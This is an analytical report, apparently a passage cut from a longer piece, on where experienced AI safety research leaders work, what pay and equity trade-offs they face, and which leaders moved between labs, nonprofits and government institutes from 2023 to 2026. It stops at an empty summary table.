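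He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later, as models became more capable and harder to monitor. He was not a research lead, so his reasons are only indirect evidence about people who are.

Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he named no particular decision. He wanted to write, perhaps study poetry, and spend more time on coaching and community building. Another research post at a nonprofit, even with complete independence, probably would not have suited him.

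Fear of a catastrophe also doesn't distinguish those who leave from those who stay. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, another research lead who has stayed at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, most senior lab staff already think AI is dangerous, and nonprofits need to persuade them that they would do more about it elsewhere.

### Whether stated reasons can be trusted

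Carlsmith may well have joined Anthropic for the reasons he gives, but he also had a financial incentive. He planned to accept equity, partly to donate more and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He acknowledges that owning it could bias his judgement when safety would cost the company money. An Anthropic employee replied that they had never noticed equity affecting what they argued for at work. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is a good reason not to rely on people's own accounts of their motives.

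People who leave can be biased too. Someone about to join METR has an obvious reason to believe in independent checks, and someone who resigned on principle will want the principle to have mattered.

A move that costs money is better evidence of reasons other than pay. If a research lead gives up $300,000 a year to join a nonprofit, the job's other advantages must be worth at least that much to them. But the loss doesn't show which advantage mattered, and the lead might just have disliked a manager. It is also weaker evidence if the lead already has $20 million in vested shares. Coxon's forfeited equity makes his stated concern more believable. Benton left less than three months before Anthropic listed, so he probably lost unvested equity too, but the amount is not public.

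Timing alone is weak evidence of why someone left a lab. Dean signed a pledge in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons, and he left Google a few months after the Pentagon deal. Turner, who had urged him to act, welcomed the departure but accepts that no public information connects it to the deal.

Declined offers rarely become public, but they can be more useful because they show what the person gave up. If a lead turns down $900,000 a year at a lab for $500,000 at METR, the other differences between the jobs are together worth at least $400,000 a year to them.

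Changes in only one of the labs' advantages would also help show why research leads stay. For example, when outsiders get better model access but pay stays the same, more leads should leave if they were staying mainly for access, but better access should make little difference if they were staying mainly for equity.

Carlsmith discusses paying safety staff entirely in cash, with total pay about equal to their colleagues'. This would remove the conflict of interest that equity creates and make their stated motives easier to believe. They would also have no unvested shares to forfeit if they left, which may be one reason for a lab not to do it.

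### How much pay scientists give up to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) studied a similar choice among biologists. He surveyed biologists, many of them finishing postdoctoral posts, about their job offers. His main sample had 66 people with at least two research offers each, 166 offers in total. For each offer, he recorded the salary and whether the employer would let the biologist publish.

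Stern compared the job offers that each scientist had received and found that employers who allowed publishing paid about 25% less. Across all the offers, salary had almost no relationship to permission to publish, because the most able scientists tended to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Comparing average pay at METR and a lab could mislead in the same way if their staff differ in ability.

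If AI researchers value freedom to publish as much as Stern's biologists did, a research lead earning $422,000, the top of the labs' usual European range, would accept a 25% pay cut for it, or about $106,000 a year. That is less than half the pay cut from moving to the top of AISI's range, and about a third of the $325,000 a year from the late-2026 Anthropic equity award described earlier, so freedom to publish would not make up for either loss on its own. Someone who believes that independent work could help prevent a catastrophe might accept a much larger cut.

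The 25% figure is uncertain. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, and the salary analysis used at most 123 offers, so the estimate depends on roughly a dozen jobs that did not allow it. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount became smaller and only marginally significant. He also measured what employers offered, which can differ from what each scientist would have accepted.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in how freely they could publish. The answers varied widely. Some scientists cared little about publishing or even saw it as a burden, while the more able ones generally wanted more money to give it up. The choices were hypothetical, with no real job or salary at stake. Still, the result is encouraging for nonprofits, because the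 people who most value the freedom to publish may also be among the strongest candidates.

Nonprofits' own staff may be a poor guide to what research leaders at labs value. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. If AI researchers sort themselves in a similar way, a typical lab lead will value computing power more, and publishing less, than the people already working at METR or Redwood.

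### What better outside access would change

Better access to unreleased models would let nonprofits do more of the research that now requires a lab job. Outside teams could measure dangerous capabilities before release, study a model's internal workings and look for ways around a company's monitoring. METR and Redwood have done some work of this kind, but a research programme needs more than a few days in a company's offices. A research leader planning two years of work needs assurance that access will continue and enough computing power to use it.

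Access would help much less with safety work inside production systems, the software through which a lab serves its models to customers. MATS found in its interviews that frontier labs treat this as a separate job from safety research. A new safeguard has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS concluded that nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab. The work also requires senior software engineers, and labs mostly recruit them internally because existing staff already know the company's systems.

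A research lead outside a lab could show that a safeguard works in an experiment, but the lab would still have to fit it into the product and decide whether to release it. Even an evaluator inside the company may be able to report that a safeguard is missing but lack the power to add it. Better access to frontier models would therefore make nonprofits more attractive to leads who mainly want to understand and test those models, but leads who want to build safeguards into them would still have a good reason to stay at a lab.

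## Do lab safety teams employ most experienced research leaders?

The evidence shows that Anthropic alone employs many more experienced safety researchers than METR does, but it does not settle whether lab safety teams employ more than half of experienced research leaders. If they do, a nonprofit that needs a leader will usually have to persuade someone to give up unvested lab equity. Otherwise, nonprofits and government institutes can look in universities or recruit from each other.

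### What to count

The lab share is a fraction:

**Lab share = experienced leaders in lab safety teams ÷ all experienced safety research leaders in labs, nonprofits, government institutes and universities**

To calculate the share of experienced research leaders who work on lab safety teams, you have to decide how many years make a leader experienced. A five-year minimum would have excluded Neel Nanda when 80,000 Hours interviewed him at 26. He already led a team at Google DeepMind and had worked for about four years on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers.

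The answer also depends on whether the count includes people at labs who once led safety research and now do something else. Jared Kaplan, for example, worked on safety before he co-founded Anthropic, but his job as its chief science officer covers much more than safety.

The numbers in this table are invented, and they show only how far these two choices can move the answer.

| Research leaders (invented numbers) | At least 2 years | At least 5 years | At least 8 years |
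|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety teams | 110 | 40 | 12 |
| Nonprofits | 45 | 20 | 8 |
| Government institutes | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Universities | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| **Lab share** | **55%** | **44%** | **30%** |
| Lab staff who have left safety work | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| **Lab share if they count as lab leaders** | **59%** | **52%** | **44%** |
| **Lab share if they count only in the total** | **50%** | **38%** | **24%** |

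Lab safety teams employ most research leaders with at least two years of experience, but not most of those with at least five. If lab staff who have left safety work are also counted as lab leaders, labs have the majority at five years too.

The right version depends on the purpose. A nonprofit estimating how many possible recruits work at labs should include people who have left safety work, because they could still lead a team. Someone who wants to know where people are directing safety research today should exclude them entirely. Counting them only in the total shows how much of the world's experience in leading safety research the lab safety teams are using.

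The lab share falls with experience in this table because the example assumes that professors have the longest careers. The real pattern could be the opposite, since some of the field's earliest researchers joined labs years ago. If labs employed 24 of the 40 most experienced leaders instead of 12, their share in the last column would be 60%.

The lab share also depends on who counts as a research leader. Training programmes such as MATS employ many research managers, and adding 20 of them to the two-year column would cut the lab share from 55% to 50%. Professors are even harder to classify, because many supervise work on topics such as robustness or interpretability without thinking of themselves as AI safety researchers. Counting 60 professors instead of 25 would cut the lab share from 55% to 47%.

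### Beth Barnes's comparison of METR and Anthropic

A 2026 argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, led to a detailed comparison of two employers. One commenter, apparently habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum, argued that the field had put most of its resources into getting companies and governments to promise to slow down if AI models became dangerous enough, and that this plan had failed. He described METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models, as central to the plan.

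METR's head, Beth Barnes, disputed the part about talent. She thought only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. She said she tracks this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

Another commenter disagreed. They recognised about half the names on METR's staff list and named 14 long-time members of the AI safety community on it, including Barnes. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018, and Hjalmar Wijk had held two summer research fellowships in 2019.

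Barnes went through the 14 one at a time. She had already counted Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan, and she added David Rein, whom the challenger had missed and whom she considered the clearest example. She accepted that she and Cotra could reasonably count, and she was unsure about Thomas Kwa. The other nine, in her view, had not held full-time technical safety jobs. For example, METR had hired Wijk partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science and Nikola Jurkovic straight after his undergraduate degree. More than one of the 14 had also been unusually free to join METR because health, location or other personal circumstances made other jobs difficult.

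She conceded part of the point, editing her original comment to stress that she meant full-time roles and calling her earlier wording an overstatement. But she stood by her view that METR had not greatly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers.

She argued that Anthropic was very different, with "a huge number of people with multiple years experience" in technical safety. She named 30 of them from memory. By her grouping, 21 had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full-time on safety in universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of the 30. She thought there were probably about 30 more whom she was unsure of, or who were borderline cases like those at METR.

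By her strict definition, Anthropic had about ten times as many experienced people as METR, with 30 against three. Adding the borderline cases brings Anthropic to about 60, and counting Rein and everyone the challenger named brings METR to 15, which lowers the ratio to four to one. Anthropic is well ahead under both definitions, although METR's count is five times higher under the looser one.

### Why the list is not a count of leaders

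Barnes listed experienced staff, and many experienced researchers don't lead anybody. Some people on her list do, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who are both among the nine from universities and nonprofits. If between a third and two-thirds of the 30 lead research, Anthropic has 10 to 20 leaders among them.

Barnes's list also leaves out people who might qualify, such as Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team before he joined Anthropic. She may have been thinking of technical work, but a count of leaders in all kinds of safety research would need to include people like him.

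Barnes probably remembers people from some employers better than from others. *Beth Barnes*, a short staff profile from METR, describes her earlier work at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, so she presumably knows many people from those two labs. She may know fewer who came to Anthropic from universities, which would make the count of nine too low. The total of 30 is also more likely to be too low than too high, because she is more likely to have forgotten people than to have invented them.

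METR's figure is flawed in a different way because it leaves out anyone who gained the experience at METR. Barnes was answering a question about whom METR had taken from other safety work, so she counted people by what they did before they arrived. Wijk had never held a full-time safety job when METR hired him, but he later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and a count of experienced people at METR today would surely include him. Some Anthropic staff must also have learned safety research on the job, so Anthropic's figure needs the same correction, and the effect on the ratio is unclear.

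METR's low figure is also partly deliberate, because METR tries not to hire people away from useful safety work. It would therefore make few experienced hires even if it could afford more, so the three it made are poor evidence that it kept losing candidates to the labs.

The figure has probably risen since the exchange. By late November 2026, METR listed Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist in August, among its technical staff. His move adds an experienced researcher to METR but doesn't change the labs' share, because he already worked outside the labs.

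### Whether Anthropic took leaders from everyone else

One participant in the exchange agreed with Barnes about METR and went further about the labs, saying that Anthropic has had a "massive negative" effect on the availability of technical safety talent and that Google DeepMind's safety team has probably had a moderate negative effect.

Barnes's own grouping complicates the claim about Anthropic. Seven in ten of the people she named came from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so their move to Anthropic didn't directly take them from nonprofits or universities. Some of them had also worked outside the labs, including Daniel Ziegler, who spent time at Redwood, so the number with a nonprofit background is higher than nine.

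The size of the effect depends on what the 30 would have done if Anthropic had not existed. If a quarter of the 21 would have left their labs for nonprofits, government or universities, and two-thirds of the nine would have stayed outside, then Anthropic deprived other employers of about 11 experienced people. That is nearly four times as many as Barnes counted at METR. For organisations this small, a shortfall of 11 people could reasonably justify the word "massive".

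Having fewer researchers available to nonprofits also doesn't necessarily mean that less safety research gets done. A researcher who moves from Redwood to Anthropic and keeps studying the same problem is no longer available to Redwood, but the field still has the research. The field loses more if the researcher switches to making models more capable or can no longer publish.

The same participant thought that Google DeepMind's effect was smaller because many of its staff prefer to live in London. Someone who refuses to leave London would never have joined METR in Berkeley, so METR loses nothing when Google DeepMind hires them. But Google DeepMind competes directly with AISI and Apollo, which are both in London, so its hiring can affect them much more than it affects American nonprofits.

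The commenter who appears to be habryka accepted that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but called METR and Apollo the "runner-ups right after the labs". He also thought the people who had gone to the labs to work on their safety policies were now very unlikely to leave. Barnes replied that she thought AISI was much larger than METR or Apollo. She added that if the concern was generalists, entrepreneurs and communicators, Coefficient Giving had more of them than METR.

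Based on Barnes's reply, AISI may have the largest group of safety researchers outside the labs, so estimating the labs' share by comparing them only with nonprofits would leave out that group. But a large institute does not necessarily have many research leaders, and Barnes gave no numbers.

The challenger also objected to counting people at all, because they thought many of the METR staff on the list of 14 had much more potential to do good than most of the people Barnes had named at Anthropic. If leaders differ that much, a lab could employ most of them without employing most of the ability that nonprofits need. Counting can't resolve this, because people in the field disagree about which work is valuable.

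### Headcounts by employer

Public headcounts show roughly how large an employer is, but it is hard to estimate from them how many research leaders it has. METR's website names 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, and lists its leadership and policy staff separately. All 25 have the title "Technical Staff", whether they direct projects or are new hires.

| Employer | What the headcount covers | Number | What it leaves unclear |
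|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Named technical staff, November 2026 | 25 | Who leads research |
| Anthropic | All employees, September 2026 | About 5,300 | Who works on safety |
| Anthropic | Experienced technical safety staff whom Barnes named in 2026 | 30 | Who leads research, and whom she forgot |
| EU AI Office | All staff, late 2025 | About 125 | Who does technical work |
| AISI | Barnes's impression in 2026 | "A lot larger" than METR or Apollo | The number of safety researchers |

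Anthropic's total headcount is the least useful of these figures. If the company had 50 safety research leaders, they would make up less than 1% of its staff, and doubling their number would not noticeably change the total.

Labs probably employ a smaller share of safety research leaders than of safety researchers, so even a good count of researchers at every employer would overstate the labs' share of leaders. A five-person nonprofit needs someone to choose its research questions, while five more researchers at a lab can often join an existing team. If labs employed 400 safety researchers, with one leader for every eight, and all other employers had 200, with one leader for every four, the labs would have two-thirds of the researchers but only half of the leaders (50 out of 100).

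This also means that one departure can take a larger share of a nonprofit's leadership than of a lab's. If one of a lab's 20 research leads leaves, the other 19 can share the work, while a nonprofit that loses its only lead has to find another or stop the work.

### Where people from training programmes go

Training programmes can track their participants for years, including those who leave the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded AI safety organisations. Chris Clay compiled figures for several technical and governance programmes and also arrived at about 80%, but gave several reasons to doubt it. The true figure for all programmes could well be lower, particularly for short or remote ones and for those that admit people less committed to safety.

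These percentages don't separate labs from other employers. If 80 of 100 MATS alumni worked in AI safety, the figure would be 80% whether 20 or 60 of them were at labs. Most alumni are also too junior to count as research leaders, so even a complete breakdown by employer would mainly show where future leaders are starting their careers.

The 10% of alumni who founded organisations, if that figure is right, are more relevant because a founder normally has to lead something. Nearly all of them were presumably outside the frontier labs when they started. But several may have founded the same organisation, and some organisations will have closed or lost their founders to a lab. A founder two years out of a fellowship might also not count as experienced by any standard.

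Nanda's former mentees are another small sample. He had mentored about 50 junior researchers, and Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, writes that seven of them now work at major AI companies. That is about 14%, which is lower than one might expect given that Nanda runs a team at one of those companies. The others could be at nonprofits, in universities, still studying or out of the field, and the seven may not all work on safety. His mentees are also a selected group, so we can infer little from this percentage about junior researchers in general.

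To help show whether lab safety teams employ most experienced research leaders, a programme would need to record each person's employer, whether they work on safety and whether they direct anyone else's research. It would also need to repeat the survey every year or two, because someone who joins a lab at 24 and leaves at 30 to run a nonprofit would look like a loss to the nonprofits in the first survey and a gain in the last.

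### Leaders whom the labs train

Even if labs employed most experienced research leaders, that would not prove they had left fewer for other organizations, because labs also train people who might never have led research otherwise. Nanda worked at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, and he was leading a team there after about four years in the field. Barnes says that 21 of the 30 people on her list had gained several years of safety experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the labs had trained many of the people they now employ.

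Some of these leaders end up outside the labs. Barnes worked on AI safety at OpenAI before she founded METR, so METR has benefited somewhat from the training she got at a lab. Nanda, a research lead at a lab, has done much of his mentoring through MATS, so other organisations can hire the people he teaches.

However, nobody knows how many of these people would have become leaders anyway. The labs select very able researchers, some of whom would otherwise have learned to run a team at a university or nonprofit. Nonprofits also train leaders from scratch, as METR did with Wijk. When a lab hires an experienced lead from a nonprofit, the nonprofit loses that person and the training they would have given junior researchers.

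The whole field can gain leaders while nonprofits lose them. Suppose a research lead at a nonprofit would have trained two new leaders over the next five years, and both would have stayed outside the labs. The lead joins a lab instead and, with more colleagues and computing power, trains six. The field then has seven leaders instead of three, but nonprofits have three fewer. They make up that loss only if three of the six new leaders leave the lab to join them.

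Leaders trained at a lab could later move to nonprofits, but unvested equity gives them a reason to stay. A nonprofit that loses its lead to a lab also has to find a replacement now, and the lab's trainees may not be ready to run a team until 2030 or later.

The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat every leader at a lab as a loss to the rest of the field, but it is a weaker reply to a nonprofit that cannot find a research lead this year. The strongest evidence for the argument would be a steady flow of experienced people from lab safety teams to independent organisations.

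### How many outside leaders would outnumber the labs

Barnes's figures can be used to estimate how many leaders would have to work outside the labs to outnumber those inside, but not to calculate the labs' actual share. If half of the 30 people she named lead safety research, Anthropic has 15 leaders. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have as many, the three labs have 30. The labs would then employ a minority of leaders if nonprofits, government institutes and universities together had more than 30. Universities around the world might have that many by themselves, depending on which professors count.

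A higher estimate makes a lab majority more plausible. If Anthropic has 60 experienced people, all of them lead research, and the other two labs together again match it, the three labs have 120 research leaders. More than 120 would have to work outside the labs to outnumber them, which is a lot for a field in which many organisations have only one or two. But it is very unlikely that all 60 lead research, and the number for the other two labs is a guess.

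The counts do support the narrower conclusion that Anthropic has many experienced safety researchers, at least several times as many as METR on any definition used in the exchange. A nonprofit looking for someone with years of technical safety experience would be unwise to ignore Anthropic. But it shouldn't assume that nearly all the possible leaders are at labs, because nobody in the exchange counted those at AISI or in universities.

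A modest survey could improve on this. Researchers could list people who have recently supervised published safety work, add names from employers whose staff publish little, and contact a random sample of 100. They would ask each person where they work, whether they still work on safety, how many years they have done so and whose research they direct. If nearly everyone answered and half of the sample worked in lab safety teams, the true share for the people on the list would probably lie between 40% and 60%. That might not show whether labs employ most of the experienced leaders, but it would rule out the claim that they employ almost all of them.

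## Moves between labs, nonprofits and governments since 2023

At least 19 people who led AI safety research, or went on to lead it in their next job, have left a lab, nonprofit or government institute since the start of 2023. Most of their known moves began at a lab. Resignations from labs get more news coverage than quiet hires, so this doesn't show that labs lose leaders faster than they hire them.

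### Which moves count

A move counts if the person worked on AI safety or governance research and led research or a team in either the old job or the new one. Founders therefore qualify even if they had never managed anyone before. Officials who ran an institute without directing its research don't qualify, nor do executives outside safety. People with no clear leadership role in either job are listed in a separate table.

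This section classifies each move by the employer the person had just left. Because several people came from funders and policy groups, the nonprofit category includes these as well as safety nonprofits.

### Into the labs

Two senior people from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later joined Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, spent time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, before joining Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his hiring was unusual. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025 and started at Anthropic in mid-November. According to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he had worked at the funder since the start of 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, such as those about how soon transformative AI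 might arrive.

Neither move took a research lead from METR or Redwood. The people who left safety nonprofits for Anthropic were often less senior at the time. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, when he left for Anthropic in January 2023. He now leads Anthropic's alignment science work, and Benton names Hubinger as his former manager. Fabien Roger moved from Redwood to Anthropic in 2024. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, was a postdoc at Northeastern University before he joined.

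A list of departing leaders compiled in 2023 would have missed Hubinger, who left MIRI and was running a team a few years later. Much of what nonprofits lose to labs may be researchers like him, who become leaders only after they leave. This loss is hard to see at the time, and hard to measure afterwards because nobody knows which researchers would have become leaders if they had stayed.

### From one lab to another

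Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until both left in May 2024. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024). In August, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also joined Anthropic. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, so Anthropic may have gained a very good researcher but not a manager. He left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, another new company.

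Andrea Vallone also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. At Anthropic she reports to Leike. There is no evidence that he recruited her, but when a lab hires a respected leader, it gains someone the leader's former colleagues already know.

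Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to join OpenAI as Head of Preparedness in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* also mentions his departure.

None of these four moves changed the total number of leaders at the labs. They show that some safety leaders will leave an employer they know well, which nonprofits need them to do. But in each case, the new employer could also offer shares.

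### Into new AI companies

Nonprofits also compete with companies that former lab leaders start. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems team, left in late 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with other former OpenAI staff. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research companies founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion, or about $800 million each on average. Not all of them work on safety, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

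Safe Superintelligence alone has reportedly raised $8 billion. It says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so a research lead can join it for reasons similar to those for joining a nonprofit, and also receive shares. It is disputable whether the company should count as a safety organisation, because it also intends to make AI more capable. The table below lists such companies separately from the established labs and the nonprofits.

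### Out to nonprofits

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI leader who advised the company on its readiness for more capable AI, left that October and had no new organisation at the end of the year. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 and promotes outside audits of frontier labs.

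Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 to start Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google. Sampura has raised $6.5 million. Jain had considered working independently and mentoring younger scientists, and first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, according to NDTV Profit. Jake Mendel, a programme officer there, said the funder encouraged Jain to propose something more ambitious. It then funded his work for the next 18 months. Jain was a member of a safety team at DeepMind, but nothing suggests he led it, so he counts as a leader because of his new role.

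Safe Superintelligence has raised more than 1,200 times as much money as Sampura. The comparison is a little unfair because Sampura is new and does not plan to train frontier models, but both organisations may try to recruit the same experienced researchers.

METR recruited two researchers from lab safety teams. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind around 22 August 2026, and Joe Benton left Anthropic about a week later. Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind. Neither man is known to have led a team, however, and Engels joined METR as a member of technical staff.

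Ryan Greenblatt, who is more senior than Engels or Benton, moved from Redwood to METR. Both organizations are nonprofits, so his move did not change the total number of leaders at nonprofits, but it left Redwood with one fewer.

### Into and out of government

The British government hired two leaders from labs within a few months. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, joined the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in October 2023, shortly before the taskforce became AISI. She later became AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind in December to become a research director at AISI, but didn't start until April 2024, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. He writes in an earlier essay, *Why I joined AISI*, that he had led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team and, before that, a team at OpenAI.

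The US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, so the institute recruited him from outside the labs. CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety* (2024) makes the appointment sound like a move from a lab to government. A table that recorded only his first and last employers would omit the nonprofit.

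His later career is even harder to classify. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. He remains a senior technical adviser at the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but recuses himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, the institute hired him to design and run tests of frontier models. The government has therefore kept him on staff but lost his help with the work it hired him to do, a loss that would not appear in a count of job moves.

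Several others have left both institutes:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser and founding member of AISI, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic.
- Oliver Ilott stopped running AISI, and Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

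The table omits all three people because none of them mainly directed research. If it included them, Kelly's move would be the only one listed from a government institute to a lab.

Irving's departure probably matters most for AISI's research. By 2026 he was its chief scientist, and he decided to leave for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He has founded Resolution there, a nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments to find better grounds for confidence that advanced AI will behave as intended. Two members of AISI's alignment team are co-founders, and more are joining. Resolution is partly a merger, since it also brings in the staff of Timaeus, a smaller nonprofit.

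AISI lost several researchers along with their leader. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. It plans to give a few research directors broad control over their own areas. Its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other organizations.

Irving will continue to advise AISI, and he has publicly invited other people at research-director level to apply for his old job. He has now led research at a lab, a government body and a nonprofit. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a lab, but working at AISI changed his mind. A government post can therefore lead someone from a lab to a nonprofit, though Irving is only one example.

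### Where people who resigned in 2026 went

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February and planned to return to Britain and study poetry, so he appears to have left safety research, at least for a while.

Four people responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI in July and August, including Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke joined in 2021 and ran safety systems from 2024, when he succeeded Weng. Agarwal had led safety teams, and Bakalar was head of ethics for less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covers all of these exits. Where Heidecke, Agarwal and Bakalar went next is unknown.

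The fourth, Joshua Achiam, had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's stated mission. Early in 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left in July after nearly nine years. He plans to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), but his new employer, if he has one, is also unknown.

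It isn't clear that all four chose to leave. OpenAI was reorganising its safety teams, and Heidecke's departure followed a decision to put safety and research under a single vice-president. An anonymous source told Axios that the wider run of executive departures was an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. That remark may not apply to the safety staff, but it is a reason to doubt that every exit was a protest or that everyone who left is available to a nonprofit.

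OpenAI replaced Heidecke on an interim basis with Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams there. Few nonprofits have a second person ready to take over.

Among researchers without a clear leadership role, Benton and Engels went to METR, and Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Press coverage of others, including Alex Turner at Google DeepMind and Zoë Hitzig at OpenAI, focused much more on why they resigned than on what they would do next. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

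### The moves in date order

Each date is the month the person left the old job or, if that is unclear, the month the new job began or became public. Where the source column names no publication, the information comes from the person's own announcement, an employer's website or general press coverage.

| Date | Person | Old role | New role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Jade Leung | Led governance work, OpenAI | Frontier AI Taskforce, later AISI | UK government |
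| Dec 2023 | Geoffrey Irving | Led Scalable Alignment Team, DeepMind | Research director, AISI | *Reflections on AISI* |
| Apr 2024 | Paul Christiano | Head, Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | CDO Magazine |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Founder, AI Futures Project | Roose, for the resignation |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | Alignment research, Anthropic | Fortune |
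| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | Founder, Safe Superintelligence | Fortune |
| Aug 2024 | John Schulman | Co-founder, OpenAI | Alignment research, Anthropic | Fortune |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | Founder, AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Own announcement |
| Nov 2024 | Lilian Weng | Led safety systems, OpenAI | Co-founder, Thinking Machines Lab | Stan, for the old role |
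| Jan 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder, Open Philanthropy, then Carnegie | Safety planning, Anthropic | Press coverage |
| Feb 2025 | John Schulman | Alignment research, Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab | Press coverage |
| Oct 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Led a research team, Open Philanthropy | Design of Claude's character, Anthropic | *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* |
| Jan 2026 | Andrea Vallone | Led Model Policy research, OpenAI | Alignment team, Anthropic | The Decoder |
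| Feb 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Safety work, Anthropic | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | PC Gamer, for the exit |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | Planned to study poetry | PC Gamer |
| May 2026 | Rishub Jain | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind | Co-founder, Sampura Research | NDTV Profit |
| Jul 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Unknown | Stan |
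| Jul 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly led mission alignment, OpenAI | Safe AI work outside a major lab, employer unknown | AInauten |
| Jul 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | Previously led safety teams, OpenAI | Unknown | Axios |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Founder, Resolution | *Reflections on AISI* |
| By Nov 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | Chief scientist, Redwood Research | Technical staff, METR | METR |

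The next table lists people who had no clear leadership role in either job when they moved.

| Date | Person | Old employer | New employer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 | Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic | Own announcement |
| 2024 | Fabien Roger | Redwood Research | Anthropic | Own profile |
| Aug 2026 | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | METR | The Indian Express |
| Aug 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR | Benton |

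### The count by direction and year

The main table has 21 moves by 19 people, because Irving and Schulman each moved twice.

| Direction | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
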